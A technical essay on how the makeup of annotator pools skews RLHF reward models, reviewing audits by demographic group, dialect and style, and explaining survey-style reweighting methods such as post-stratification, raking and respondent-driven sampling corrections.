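When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT's reward model on held-out labelers, its accuracy fell by less than 3 points, so it had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. The closest later work, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), tested how well language models predict individual ratings on five datasets, splitting them by annotator as well as by item. It reports that the models learned mainly from examples of a person's own ratings and couldn't reproduce those ratings from demographic traits alone. Developers therefore shouldn't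 expect what a model has learned about one annotator to carry over to another person of the same age and education.

InstructGPT's held-out labelers belonged to the same workforce as its training labelers, so the small drop doesn't show that the pool was broad. In the running example, suppose a vendor's workforce is 80% group A and the reward model has learned the workforce's 70% rate of choosing the direct response. The model ranks the direct response first, which matches 70% of new labels from the training annotators and 70% from their held-out colleagues. The test shows no drop, although only 55% of the population's choices favour the direct response.

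Accuracy can hide the problem even when the test uses a random sample of the population. The model would match 55% of the sample's labels, and no ranking could do better, because the direct response really is the majority's choice. The error appears only when developers compare the model's predicted rate of 70% with the observed 55%. They can do this with the same loss they use in training:

| Predicted rate of choosing the direct response | Average loss on the population's labels |
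|---|---|
| 70% (trained on the narrow pool) | 0.738 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.693 |
| 55% (the true rate) | 0.688 |

By this measure, the model does worse than a coin toss on the disputed prompts.

If developers can't get a random sample, they can hold out a whole source of annotators, such as a vendor, a country, or everyone whose referrals trace back to one seed. A model trained on the 31-person pool that grew from an A seed would match 68% of labels from new people recruited in the same way, but only 42% of labels from the pool that grew from a B seed. A large drop shows that the sources differ, but a small drop is weaker evidence that the model would match people outside both sources, since two vendors may advertise to the same kinds of people.

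### Comparing scores with different groups' choices

Outsiders rarely know who labelled the data for a public reward model, so they can't hold out any of the annotators, but they can compare the model's scores with the opinions of people who weren't involved in its training.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models. One source of opinions was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle scored each possible answer to a question and converted the scores $r_c$ into shares,

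$$q_c = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}},$$

then compared these with the shares of people in each group who gave each answer. For $N$ ordered answers, the alignment score is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Here it equals the sum of the differences between the two sets of cumulative shares. An alignment of 1 means that the shares match exactly.

Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups of people. On PRISM, with a different distance measure, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious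 groups and people with more extreme politics less well.

These results don't show that the annotators were mostly Southerners without degrees. A reward model can align with a group just because that group's answers are evenly spread. If a model gives four ordered answers the same score, each gets a share of 25%. This model has an alignment of 0.97 with a group that divides 20/30/30/20 and 0.70 with a group that divides 60/25/10/5, although its scores favor no answer. If several reward models produce fairly even shares, they will rank the groups alike even if their annotators had nothing in common. This may partly explain why people with extreme politics had low alignment.

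Three of the seven models also share an origin, the OpenAssistant project. And a reward model learns to score chatbot responses, so its score for a survey answer such as "a very good thing" may be a poor predictor of how it would rank two full responses on the same subject.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, stayed closer to what reward models do. They took PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot responses, turned them into pairwise choices, and calculated how often each of nine reward models scored the person's preferred response higher. For each trait, they subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's:

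| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |

Li and colleagues suggest that location matters because a few countries supply much of the world's labelling work, but they had no record of the annotators, so they could not test this.

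The gap between the highest and lowest group rates can be misleading because it depends on the most unusual groups, which are often the smallest. One model had a 10-point gap between religious groups that wasn't statistically significant. The significance tests also seem to treat each person's comparisons as independent. Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so some of the reported differences are probably weaker than they look.

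Even a real gap in agreement between groups doesn't mean that the model favours one group's tastes. Suppose 80% of one group's choices favour the direct response and 60% of another's do. A reward model that ranks the direct response first matches the majority preference in both groups, but it agrees with fewer of the second group's choices because they are more evenly split.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict whether people thought two online comments deserved the same treatment from a moderator. Classifiers trained on one group's labels didn't usually predict that group better than other classifiers did. Some groups, such as annotators aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group's labels the classifier had learned from. An audit should therefore also measure how well members of a group predict one another's labels, and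 compare the reward model's accuracy for that group with the result.

A reward model's capability may also affect the gaps. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average reward between demographic groups for all eight reward models it examined. The gaps were smaller for the two models that did best on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Li and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models, though the larger models had also learned from different preference data.

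### Changing only the dialect or style

Groups may talk to chatbots about different things, which makes their choices hard to compare. Rewriting one response avoids this problem, because any difference in score must come from the rewriting.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used this approach to compare White Mainstream English with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They then used software to convert all the text into African American Language, following grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked.

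All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after the text was converted from White Mainstream English to African American Language. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average drop of 4, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. Some errors could matter for safety. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a response that revealed the PIN in White Mainstream English, but reversed that ranking in African American Language.

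When Mire and colleagues compared the two versions of the same response directly, all 17 models gave the White Mainstream English version a higher average score, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language version the higher average score, though for two of them the difference was not significant. The raters who checked the spelling rules had judged the converted text only moderately natural, so in the first test the models may have been penalising awkward writing as well as dialect. The human-written test also has a weakness, because the models scored those texts without any prompt.

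Even a clear penalty for a dialect wouldn't show that annotators disliked it, because a reward model could also make more mistakes on a dialect that was rare in its training data. RewardBench's makers also built some of its pairs by matching a strong model's answer with a weak model's and treating the strong model's answer as the better one.

Researchers can rewrite style in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model first exaggerated the feature and then rewrote the result without it, so both versions had been rewritten by a model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

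Part of that conflict could be due to chance. If 60% of people prefer one version, most members of a randomly chosen panel of three will favour the other version 35% of the time. A model that always agreed with the majority of the public would then conflict with about a third of these panels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data for the source of the skews. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that the models over-rely on small imbalances in the labels.

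This is plausible, but counting which response scores higher overstates the effect. If two responses differed only in jargon, a reward model that had perfectly learned the 54.4% choice rate for jargon would score the jargon version slightly higher every time. Converting the score gap into a predicted choice rate would show whether the model had exaggerated the preference in the labels or only reproduced it.

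### Skews that come from somewhere else

None of these tests can show that a skew came from the annotators. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of this base model has a lasting effect on the scores.

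In one study, ten leading reward models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The probabilities that the original language models gave to these words already differed in the same way.

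Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on two bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the bases narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and that still didn't close the gap with a third base, Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the team's training method deliberately preserved part of the base model.

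These experiments used single words and fairly small models, so the base model's influence on long responses could be different. But they show how an audit could mistake that influence for the annotators' preferences. An auditor who found that a reward model scores "freedom" above "love" might attribute this to annotators who value independence, when a different base model with the same annotators would have reversed the order.

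The items can also create or hide a skew. If both responses to a disputed prompt are cautious, a pool from group A and a pool from group B may give similar labels, and the reward model will learn little about directness from either. This could be common. The Community Alignment paper compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found far less variety in the models' preferences than in the people's. Developers who sample both responses from one model may never offer annotators the choice they would disagree on.

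Some labels don't come from human annotators. Starling, one of the reward models in Elle's audit, learned from AI feedback. The training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined merges several datasets, some of which developers built with help from AI models. A preference for lists in those labels could therefore come from an AI judge.

Li and colleagues found two reward models with the same base model but different preference data. The gap between religious groups was 14.9 points in the first and 9.9 in the second, and the gap between locations was 8.1 in the first and 5.1 in the second. The preference data seem to matter as well as the base model, but the two datasets could differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators.

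### Changing only the annotators

To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers would have to keep everything else the same:

1. Choose a set of comparisons, using responses from several language models so that direct and cautious answers both appear.
2. Recruit two pools, for example one through the usual vendor and one by random invitation. Collect the same number of labels from each pool on every comparison, with the same instructions.
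3. Train a reward model on each pool's labels, starting from the same base model and using the same settings. Repeat the training several times with the data in a different random order.
4. Compare the two models' score gaps on new comparisons.
5. Shuffle the annotators between the pools, keeping each person's labels together, and train again. Differences between shuffled pools show how much can arise by chance.

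Both reward models inherit the same tendencies from their shared base model, so these should largely cancel out when researchers subtract one model's score gap from the other's. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the annotators' effect depends on the base model.

Each pool would also need enough annotators. In the running example, the score gap on the disputed prompts should be about 0.85 for a pool that is 80% A and 0.20 for an evenly mixed pool, a difference of 0.65. With 40 people in each pool and many labels from each person, random variation in who joined would typically change this difference by about 0.22, so the effect would probably stand out. With only 10 in each, the typical change would be 0.44, and researchers could easily miss the effect or misjudge its size.

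No published experiment seems to have met all these conditions, although one could easily have been missed among the many small reward models researchers now train. Some studies come close. For example, *PAFO* (2026) describes training a reward model on everyone's labels and then further on a minority group's. The second model is specialised for the minority, but comparing it with the first isn't a clean test, because it has had extra training and has already learned from the majority.

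To train moderation classifiers, Lerner and colleagues recruited 1,000 annotators and had at least 10 of them judge each of 1,500 pairs of comments. They chose pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Training on different groups' labels significantly changed the classifiers' predictions. This shows that the choice of annotators can affect a trained model, but the classifiers predicted opinions about fairness and didn't score chatbot responses.

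The nearest experiment on chatbots is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The differences were small but consistent:

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the resulting models |
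|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24, roughly seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and switching between groups of annotators changed it by more than half that amount.

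The experiment differs from the full design in several ways. Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, so there was no separate reward model to examine. Each participant rated five items picked at random from 1,761, so the sets of items rated by each group only partly overlapped. The 138 Black participants could have rated at most 39% of the items. All participants came through Prolific, so the results compare demographic groups within one source and can't show the effect of using a different source.

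GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but its scores for emotional awareness may still match some groups' views better than others'. A model trained on liberals' ratings could score higher because its responses became more emotionally aware, or because GPT-4o-mini's scores match liberals' views of emotional awareness. Asking new people from both groups to compare the models' responses would help distinguish these explanations.

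Researchers could use DICES to run a small version of the experiment without recruiting annotators. Every rater in DICES judged the same 350 conversations, so two groups' labels would cover identical items. That is too few conversations to train a reward model that works on new prompts, but it might be enough to fit a simple scoring layer for each group on a fixed base model and test whether the two groups' scores differ by more than chance.

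## Reweighting annotators to match the target population

A developer who knows that a pool has too many members of group A can give their labels less weight. In post-stratification, the simplest way to do this, each person in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the pool.

The 31-person referral pool that grew from an A seed is expected to be 75.5% A, while the population is evenly split. Members of A therefore get a weight of $0.5/0.755 = 0.66$, and members of B get $0.5/0.245 = 2.04$. After weighting, each group has half the total weight, and the rate of choosing the direct response falls from 0.68 to the population's 0.55.

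The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on about eight people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{31}{0.755 \times 0.66^2 + 0.245 \times 2.04^2} \approx 23.$$

The 31 weighted people are about as informative as 23 equally weighted people. The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If 95 of 100 annotators belong to A, the weighted pool is about as informative as 19 equally weighted people.

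This approximation treats annotators as independent. The same referral tree was only as informative as 2.6 randomly sampled people for estimating A's share, but that share now comes from a census or a list of users, so the tree's sampling error in estimating it no longer matters. If annotators also resemble their recruiters in ways that nobody recorded, the pool is equivalent to fewer than 23 randomly sampled people.

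### Putting the weights into the loss

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, train reward models by multiplying each label's Bradley-Terry loss by a weight:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen},i}-r_{\text{rejected},i})}\right).$$

Without weights, the best-fitting score gap $d$ for a pair of responses matches the pool's choice rate. With weights, it matches the weighted choice rate, where $y_i$ is 1 if label $i$ favours the first response and 0 otherwise:

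$$\sigma(d) = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, the score gap in favour of the direct response falls from 0.74 to 0.20.

The loss is a sum over labels, so the weights have to correct each group's share of the labels. In an earlier example, A and B each had 50 annotators, but A supplied 65% of the labels because most of the heavy contributors were in A. Weights based on the number of people would all equal 1 and leave this imbalance uncorrected, while weights based on labels would be 0.77 for A and 1.43 for B.

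Each group's share of the labels can also differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose each group supplies half of all labels, but A supplies 80% of those on disputed prompts. Weights based on the overall shares would again equal 1, and the rate on disputed prompts would stay at 0.70. Developers can calculate weights separately for each kind of prompt, though this leaves fewer people in each group.

Reweighting can have less effect when the reward model is very flexible. If every comparison has one label and the model can fit each label separately, any positive weights lead to the same result, because the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises. Weights make a difference when comparisons share parameters or when training stops early. Developers should check that the trained model's predicted choice rates on held-out comparisons match the weighted rates.

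### Bias that remains within groups

Post-stratification assumes that the members of a group who joined the pool choose like the members who didn't. Referral can easily violate this. The first members of B to enter the A-seeded pool are people whom somebody in A knows, and they may share some of A's tastes. Suppose that they choose the direct response half the time, while B as a whole chooses it 30% of the time. The unweighted and weighted rates are then

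$$0.755 \times 0.8 + 0.245 \times 0.5 = 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

The population's rate is still 0.55, so weighting reduces the error from 18 points to 10. The remaining error is B's population share multiplied by the 20-point gap between B's members inside and outside the pool. Recruiting more annotators in the same way would not reduce it.

Partly correcting the labels may barely change the policy. With an optimisation strength of 5 and an evenly split base model, the unweighted labels lead to a policy that gives the direct response 99% of the time. Weighting removes nearly half of the labels' bias but lowers this figure only to 96%, whereas labels from the whole population would lower it to 73%.

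Weighting can make an estimate worse if two biases had been cancelling out. Suppose the annotators from B are typical of B, but those from A choose the direct response only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for A as a whole. The unweighted rate of 0.53 is close to the true rate, but weighting lowers it to 0.45, so the reward model would rank the cautious response first.

A developer can detect both problems with the random benchmark described earlier. Without it, the developer can make the weighted pool match the census exactly and still not know whether the labels have improved.

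### Weighting on several traits

Developers usually want to match the population on more than one trait. Survey statisticians have several methods for this, which need different information about the population:

| Method | Information about the population | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The share of every combination of traits | People in the pool choose like others with the same combination |
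| Raking | The share of each trait separately | As above, and the traits affect joining independently of one another |
| Inverse-probability weights | The traits of people who didn't join | Among people with the same traits, joining is unrelated to preference, and everyone has some chance of joining |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | The share of every combination of traits | As for post-stratification, and the model predicts small groups well |
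| Heckman's selection model | The traits of people who didn't join, and something that affects joining but not preference | The unrecorded causes of joining and preference follow a joint normal distribution |

Raking is useful when the developer knows, for example, how many users are under 40 and how many have a degree, but not how many are under 40 with a degree. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until both match. Suppose that half the population is under 40 and 30% has a degree. For an invented pool of 100 annotators, the first round looks like this:

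| Group | Annotators | After matching age | After matching education | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 50 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 0.32 |
| Under 40, no degree | 20 | 14.3 | 32.3 | 1.69 |
| 40 or over, degree | 20 | 33.3 | 14.5 | 0.69 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 10 | 16.7 | 37.7 | 3.62 |

Matching education leaves the under-40s at 47.8% instead of 50%, but after a few more rounds the weights converge to those in the last column. With these weights, the 100 annotators have an effective sample size of 49.

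Raking preserves the pool's association between age and education. In this pool, the odds of having a degree are 1.25 times as high for younger annotators as for older ones. If that ratio is 4 in the population, some combinations of the two traits will have the wrong weight after raking, even though the totals for each trait are correct. This matters when preferences depend on the combination, as they did with ethnicity and gender in the DICES safety ratings.

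### Estimating each person's chance of joining

Inverse-probability weighting gives an annotator who has a probability $e$ of joining the pool a weight of $1/e$. With a few distinct groups, this produces the same relative weights as post-stratification, because a group's share of the pool is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by its members' chance of joining. The method is more useful for traits such as age in years or hours of use, which don't divide people into a few groups.

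A developer who collects feedback inside a product could fit a logistic regression that uses each account's age, country and level of use to predict the probability that it gives feedback, and then weight each volunteer by the inverse of that probability. Without a list of accounts, the developer would need a random reference sample to compare with the volunteers.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, used weights of this kind in a pairwise logistic loss for customers of an online wine retailer. Their weights corrected for which wines entered the comparisons, not for which customers did. They assumed that a customer can compare two wines only after considering both, so they estimated each wine's probability of being considered and weighted each comparison by one over the product of the two probabilities. To make training manageable, they sampled comparisons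 in proportion to these weights. A reward model's developer could do the same.

The recommendations beat a benchmark based on popularity, but the rest of the preference model also contributed to that result. To reweight annotators, the developer would replace each pair's probability with each annotator's probability of joining the pool. Using both kinds of weight could make sense if the pool is unrepresentative and some kinds of response rarely appear in the comparisons.

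People with a very small chance of joining the pool get very large weights if they do join, which makes estimates less precise. Suppose 99 annotators each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50. The effective sample size is then 8.5, and that one person has a third of the total weight. Capping weights at 5 raises the effective sample size to 87 but cuts that person's share to about 5%, which brings back most of the bias the weight was meant to remove. People with no chance of joining, such as those without an account, never appear in the pool and so can't be given a weight.

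### Small groups and unrecorded traits

Dividing annotators by age, education, country and politics soon produces groups with three or four people, or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification handles this by first fitting a model that predicts each group's choice rate from its traits and pulls the estimates for small groups towards the prediction. It then averages the resulting rates, weighting each group by its share of the target population.

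In a simple version, a group's own data get a weight of approximately

$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's answer and $\tau$ is the typical difference between groups. Suppose that the overall rate is 55%, groups typically differ from it by 10 points, and all four members of a small group choose the direct response. Their data get a weight of 14%, so the estimate for the group is about 61% instead of 100%. In a group of 100 people, the weight would be 80%.

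The result is an estimated choice rate for the population, not a weight for each label, so using it in a reward model takes another step. The developer could first train a model that predicts choices from the annotator's traits as well as the responses, then average its predictions over the population to get a rate $\bar p$ for each comparison. A second, ordinary reward model could learn from that rate by minimising

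$$-\bar p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\ln\left(1-\sigma(d)\right),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=\bar p$. The quality of the result depends on how well recorded traits predict differences in preference, and several studies of annotators found that they predict individual labels poorly.

Heckman's selection model deals with traits that nobody recorded. In its basic form, a person joins if $a+u$ is positive, where $a$ reflects recorded influences such as pay and $u$ reflects everything else. The person's preference for direct responses is $m+v$, where $m$ depends on recorded traits and $v$ doesn't. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $\kappa$, the average of $v$ among people who join is

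$$\kappa\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability of joining. The ratio is 1.75 when 10% of people join and 0.80 when half do. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the people who join at these rates lean towards direct responses by 0.35 and 0.16 standard deviations more than the population does.

A developer can estimate $\kappa$ by offering a higher payment to a random subset of the people it invites. Suppose that 10% accept the ordinary offer and 50% accept the higher one, and that the average preference for direct responses is 0.19 standard deviations stronger in the first group than in the second. The estimate of $\kappa$ is then $0.19/(1.75-0.80)=0.2$, and the developer can subtract the implied bias from either group's average.

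The correction still assumes that the curve holds for the half of the population that refused even the higher payment. If it doesn't, the corrected estimate could be worse than the original. Without something like a random payment, the model separates selection from preference almost entirely through the assumed shape of the curve, which is rarely convincing. Preference labels also need a version of the correction for yes-or-no answers.

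The developer must also know who was invited and declined. Labelling companies seldom publish this, and a company that relies on referrals may not know it. A company could vary its referral payments at random, but it still wouldn't know the traits of people who never heard about the job.

### Estimating group shares from referrals

Post-stratification needs the population share of each group, which nobody may know for a group such as doctors who would be willing to label data. Zhang, Rohe and Roch (2018), in *Reducing Seed Bias in Respondent-Driven Sampling by Estimating Block Transition Probabilities*, estimate the shares from the referral record. Their method has four steps:

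1. For each pair of groups, calculate $p_{uv}$, the proportion of group $u$'s referrals that go to group $v$.
2. Calculate the share of each group that a long referral chain would settle on: $q_k = \left[\sum_v p_{kv}/p_{vk}\right]^{-1}$.
3. Divide $q_k$ by the group's average number of contacts, because well-connected groups appear too often, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Average the groups' choice rates using these shares. Within each group, the Volz-Heckathorn formula corrects for differences in people's number of contacts.

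Heckathorn's 1997 study of drug users shows how the second step works. People who preferred heroin referred someone with another preference 12.3% of the time, while people with another preference referred someone who preferred heroin 67.6% of the time. The formula gives those who preferred heroin a long-run share of $1/(1+0.123/0.676) = 84.6\%$, compared with 80% of the actual recruits.

The method can remove the seed's influence because it uses the rate at which people refer outside their own group. In the running example, members of A refer someone from B 10% of the time, whether they come early or late in the chain. The referral rates can therefore show, while the pool is still mostly A, that a long chain would settle on an even split.

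The 31-person pool is too small for this formula. Only about three of its 30 referrals cross between the groups, and the expected number from B to A is about 0.6. If there are none, the formula divides by zero. The pool of 1,023 people should have about 102 crossings, and sampling error would typically put A's estimated share off by 5 points, compared with 12.5 points for the raw share in a tree of that size.

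Zhang and colleagues prove that, for dense networks and a limited number of referrals per person, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This holds even when referrals branch too quickly for the Volz-Heckathorn estimator to improve at that rate. The proof allows the same person to join more than once, but they also simulate sampling without repeats.

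Their main simulation used 100 networks of 100,000 people, each divided into two equal groups, with 95% of ties inside a group. They drew 200 samples of 1,000 people from each network. When the answers depended entirely on group membership, their estimator had less bias and less variance than either the Volz-Heckathorn estimator or a more complicated method. It had no advantage when the groups gave the same answers, but it was clearly better than both once the groups' rates differed by more than about 40 percentage points. A and B differ by 50 points on disputed prompts, but most real gaps between annotator groups are probably much smaller.

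They also simulated referrals on 25 real friendship networks from American schools. The method estimated the share of students in high school, using grade to define the groups. It did much better than the alternatives, but the test was easy because a student's grade almost determines which school they attend. Annotators' recorded traits won't predict their preferences nearly as well.

### When recruiters prefer certain people

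Referral rates can't correct a preference that every recruiter shares. In the earlier example where everyone was twice as likely to refer a given contact from A, both groups referred someone from A two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues' formula therefore gives A a share of two thirds, and the rate of choosing the direct response stays at 0.63.

Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, use information about the contacts whom recruiters passed over. In their model, the probability that person $i$ refers contact $j$ is

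$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{b^{\top}x_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{b^{\top}x_{il}}},$$

where the sum runs over $i$'s contacts. The list $x_{ij}$ can include the contact's traits, such as education, and features of the relationship, such as an age difference. The coefficients $b$ measure how much each one matters. In an example with coefficients of 0.5 for having a higher education and −0.14 for each year of age difference, a contact who has that education and is 5 years from the recruiter's age is $e^{0.5+0.14\times5} = 3.3$ times as likely to get the referral as one who lacks it and is 10 years away.

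The researcher finds the coefficients that make the recorded referrals most likely, given everyone's contacts. These coefficients determine each person's long-run chance of joining, and their weight is one divided by that chance.

With a single preference for members of A, the calculation is simple. If recruiters favour A by a factor of $f$, a person's chance of joining is proportional to

$$f^{u}\,(f\,d_A + d_B),$$

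where $u$ is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the person's contacts in each group. With $f=2$ and five contacts in each group, the values are 30 for A and 15 for B. Halving A's weight relative to B's restores the even split and the rate of 0.55.

The contact lists also distinguish this case from one where the population is two thirds A and people refer at random. Both cases produce the same referral records, but in the second the lists would be two thirds A too, so the estimated $f$ would be 1 and the weights would correctly stay equal.

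Reinoso and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 1,000 people, of whom 16 to 17% had an infection. They drew samples of 200, starting from seven seeds, with 1,200 samples for each setting. Recruiters favoured certain contacts according to age, infection, a combination of the two, and age difference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated infection rate, in percentage points:

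| Clustering by age | Differential recruitment | Volz-Heckathorn | Lu's estimator | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| None | High | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| High | None | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| High | High | 15.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

Lu's 2013 estimator assumes random referral but uses participants' reports of how many of their contacts are infected. Much of the improvement over Volz-Heckathorn therefore comes from asking about contacts, and modelling the recruiters' preferences helps mainly when contacts also cluster. Even the best result in the last row is off by 4 points on a rate of about 17%. When clustering and differential recruitment occurred together, the confidence intervals of every method, including the new one, contained the true rate less often than they should have.

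The conditions in the simulations favoured the new method in some respects, because it had accurate information about contacts and included every trait that affected recruitment. But for a survey of 375 Venezuelans in Santiago, Reinoso and colleagues had only counts of contacts by age group and by gender. They had to correct inconsistencies in 48 participants' data and simulate each contact's age.

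To use these estimators, a labelling company would need to record who referred whom, each annotator's group, and how many eligible contacts each annotator has. The newer method also needs the contacts' traits, and the version in the table requires annotators to know how many of their contacts have the trait being estimated. Annotators can't plausibly report how many colleagues prefer blunt chatbots, but they might know how many are doctors. A company could estimate the share of doctors this way and then post-stratify by profession.

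### Copying the labels of underrepresented annotators

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on a trained model. Their method, PAIR, calculates the usual weights, rescales them, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times. If two thirds of the annotators are from group A and one third from group B, but the population is evenly split, the weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each label from B appears twice.

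The researchers simulated annotators using 3,000 tweets that real people had judged for offensive language and hate speech. They took the share of people who had called each tweet offensive and created two equally common types of annotator, one 5 to 30 percentage points less likely to call it offensive and the other more likely by the same amount. They then drew new labels at random from these probabilities and trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify the tweets.

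When the training data had six labels per tweet from the less easily offended type of annotator and only three from the other, the classifier's predicted rates of offensive language were further from the true rates than when it had six from each type. This error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating the three labels brought the error close to its level with six labels from each type. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, barely differed between the training sets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

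Copying didn't help on the full set of hate-speech labels, perhaps because hate speech was rare, but it helped on tweets where 40 to 60% of the original annotators had seen hate speech. This resembles reward modeling when people disagree about two reasonable responses. The first version of the paper measured the error for each tweet, while the published version by Eckman and colleagues compares averages over all tweets, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. The pattern was similar on both measures.

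The experiment shows that reweighting labels can change a trained model's predictions in the intended way. It can't show how well the method works on a real pool, because simulated annotators of the same type chose exactly alike. Another limitation is that the researchers trained a classifier, not a reward model.

Copying labels adds no new opinions. In the 31-person pool, using B's labels three times would make B 49% of the total, but the effective sample size would still be about 23. To estimate uncertainty, a developer should resample people before copying their labels, because treating the copies as new annotators would make the results look more precise than they are.

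### Learning the weights

Driss and colleagues weight each training label individually rather than by group, and adjust the weights to improve performance on a small set of labels that they trust. In each round, they train a reward model, calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on the trusted set, and change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The training data were about 155,000 choices by users of Arena, the chatbot comparison site. The target was a set of preferences about science, mathematics and coding from qualified people or automatic checks. Without weights, the average loss on held-out examples from the target was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion.

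This changed the subject matter and the quality of the labels but left the population whose preferences they represented the same. A developer could instead use the random benchmark as the trusted set, so that the weights move the reward model towards the choices of ordinary users. The developer wouldn't need to know which traits distinguish the pool from the population.

The benchmark's 4,000 labels from 400 people are too few to reliably determine 155,000 weights, so the learned weights could overfit. Driss and colleagues also tried calculating weights from the text of the prompt and responses, which needs 4,609 parameters however many labels there are. On one set of comparisons, this worked about as well as separate weights. Learning one weight per annotator would need even fewer parameters, but they didn't test that.

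They also found that, with a fixed number of trusted labels from the target, using 250 to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower held-out loss than using them all for either purpose. A developer with a benchmark could split its labels the same way, but should keep some participants out of both sets to test the result.

### Fairness penalties

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the reward model's loss when the model treats demographic groups differently. One version calculates, for each group, the average probability that the model gives to the responses people preferred. If these averages differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the penalty rises until training brings them closer together.

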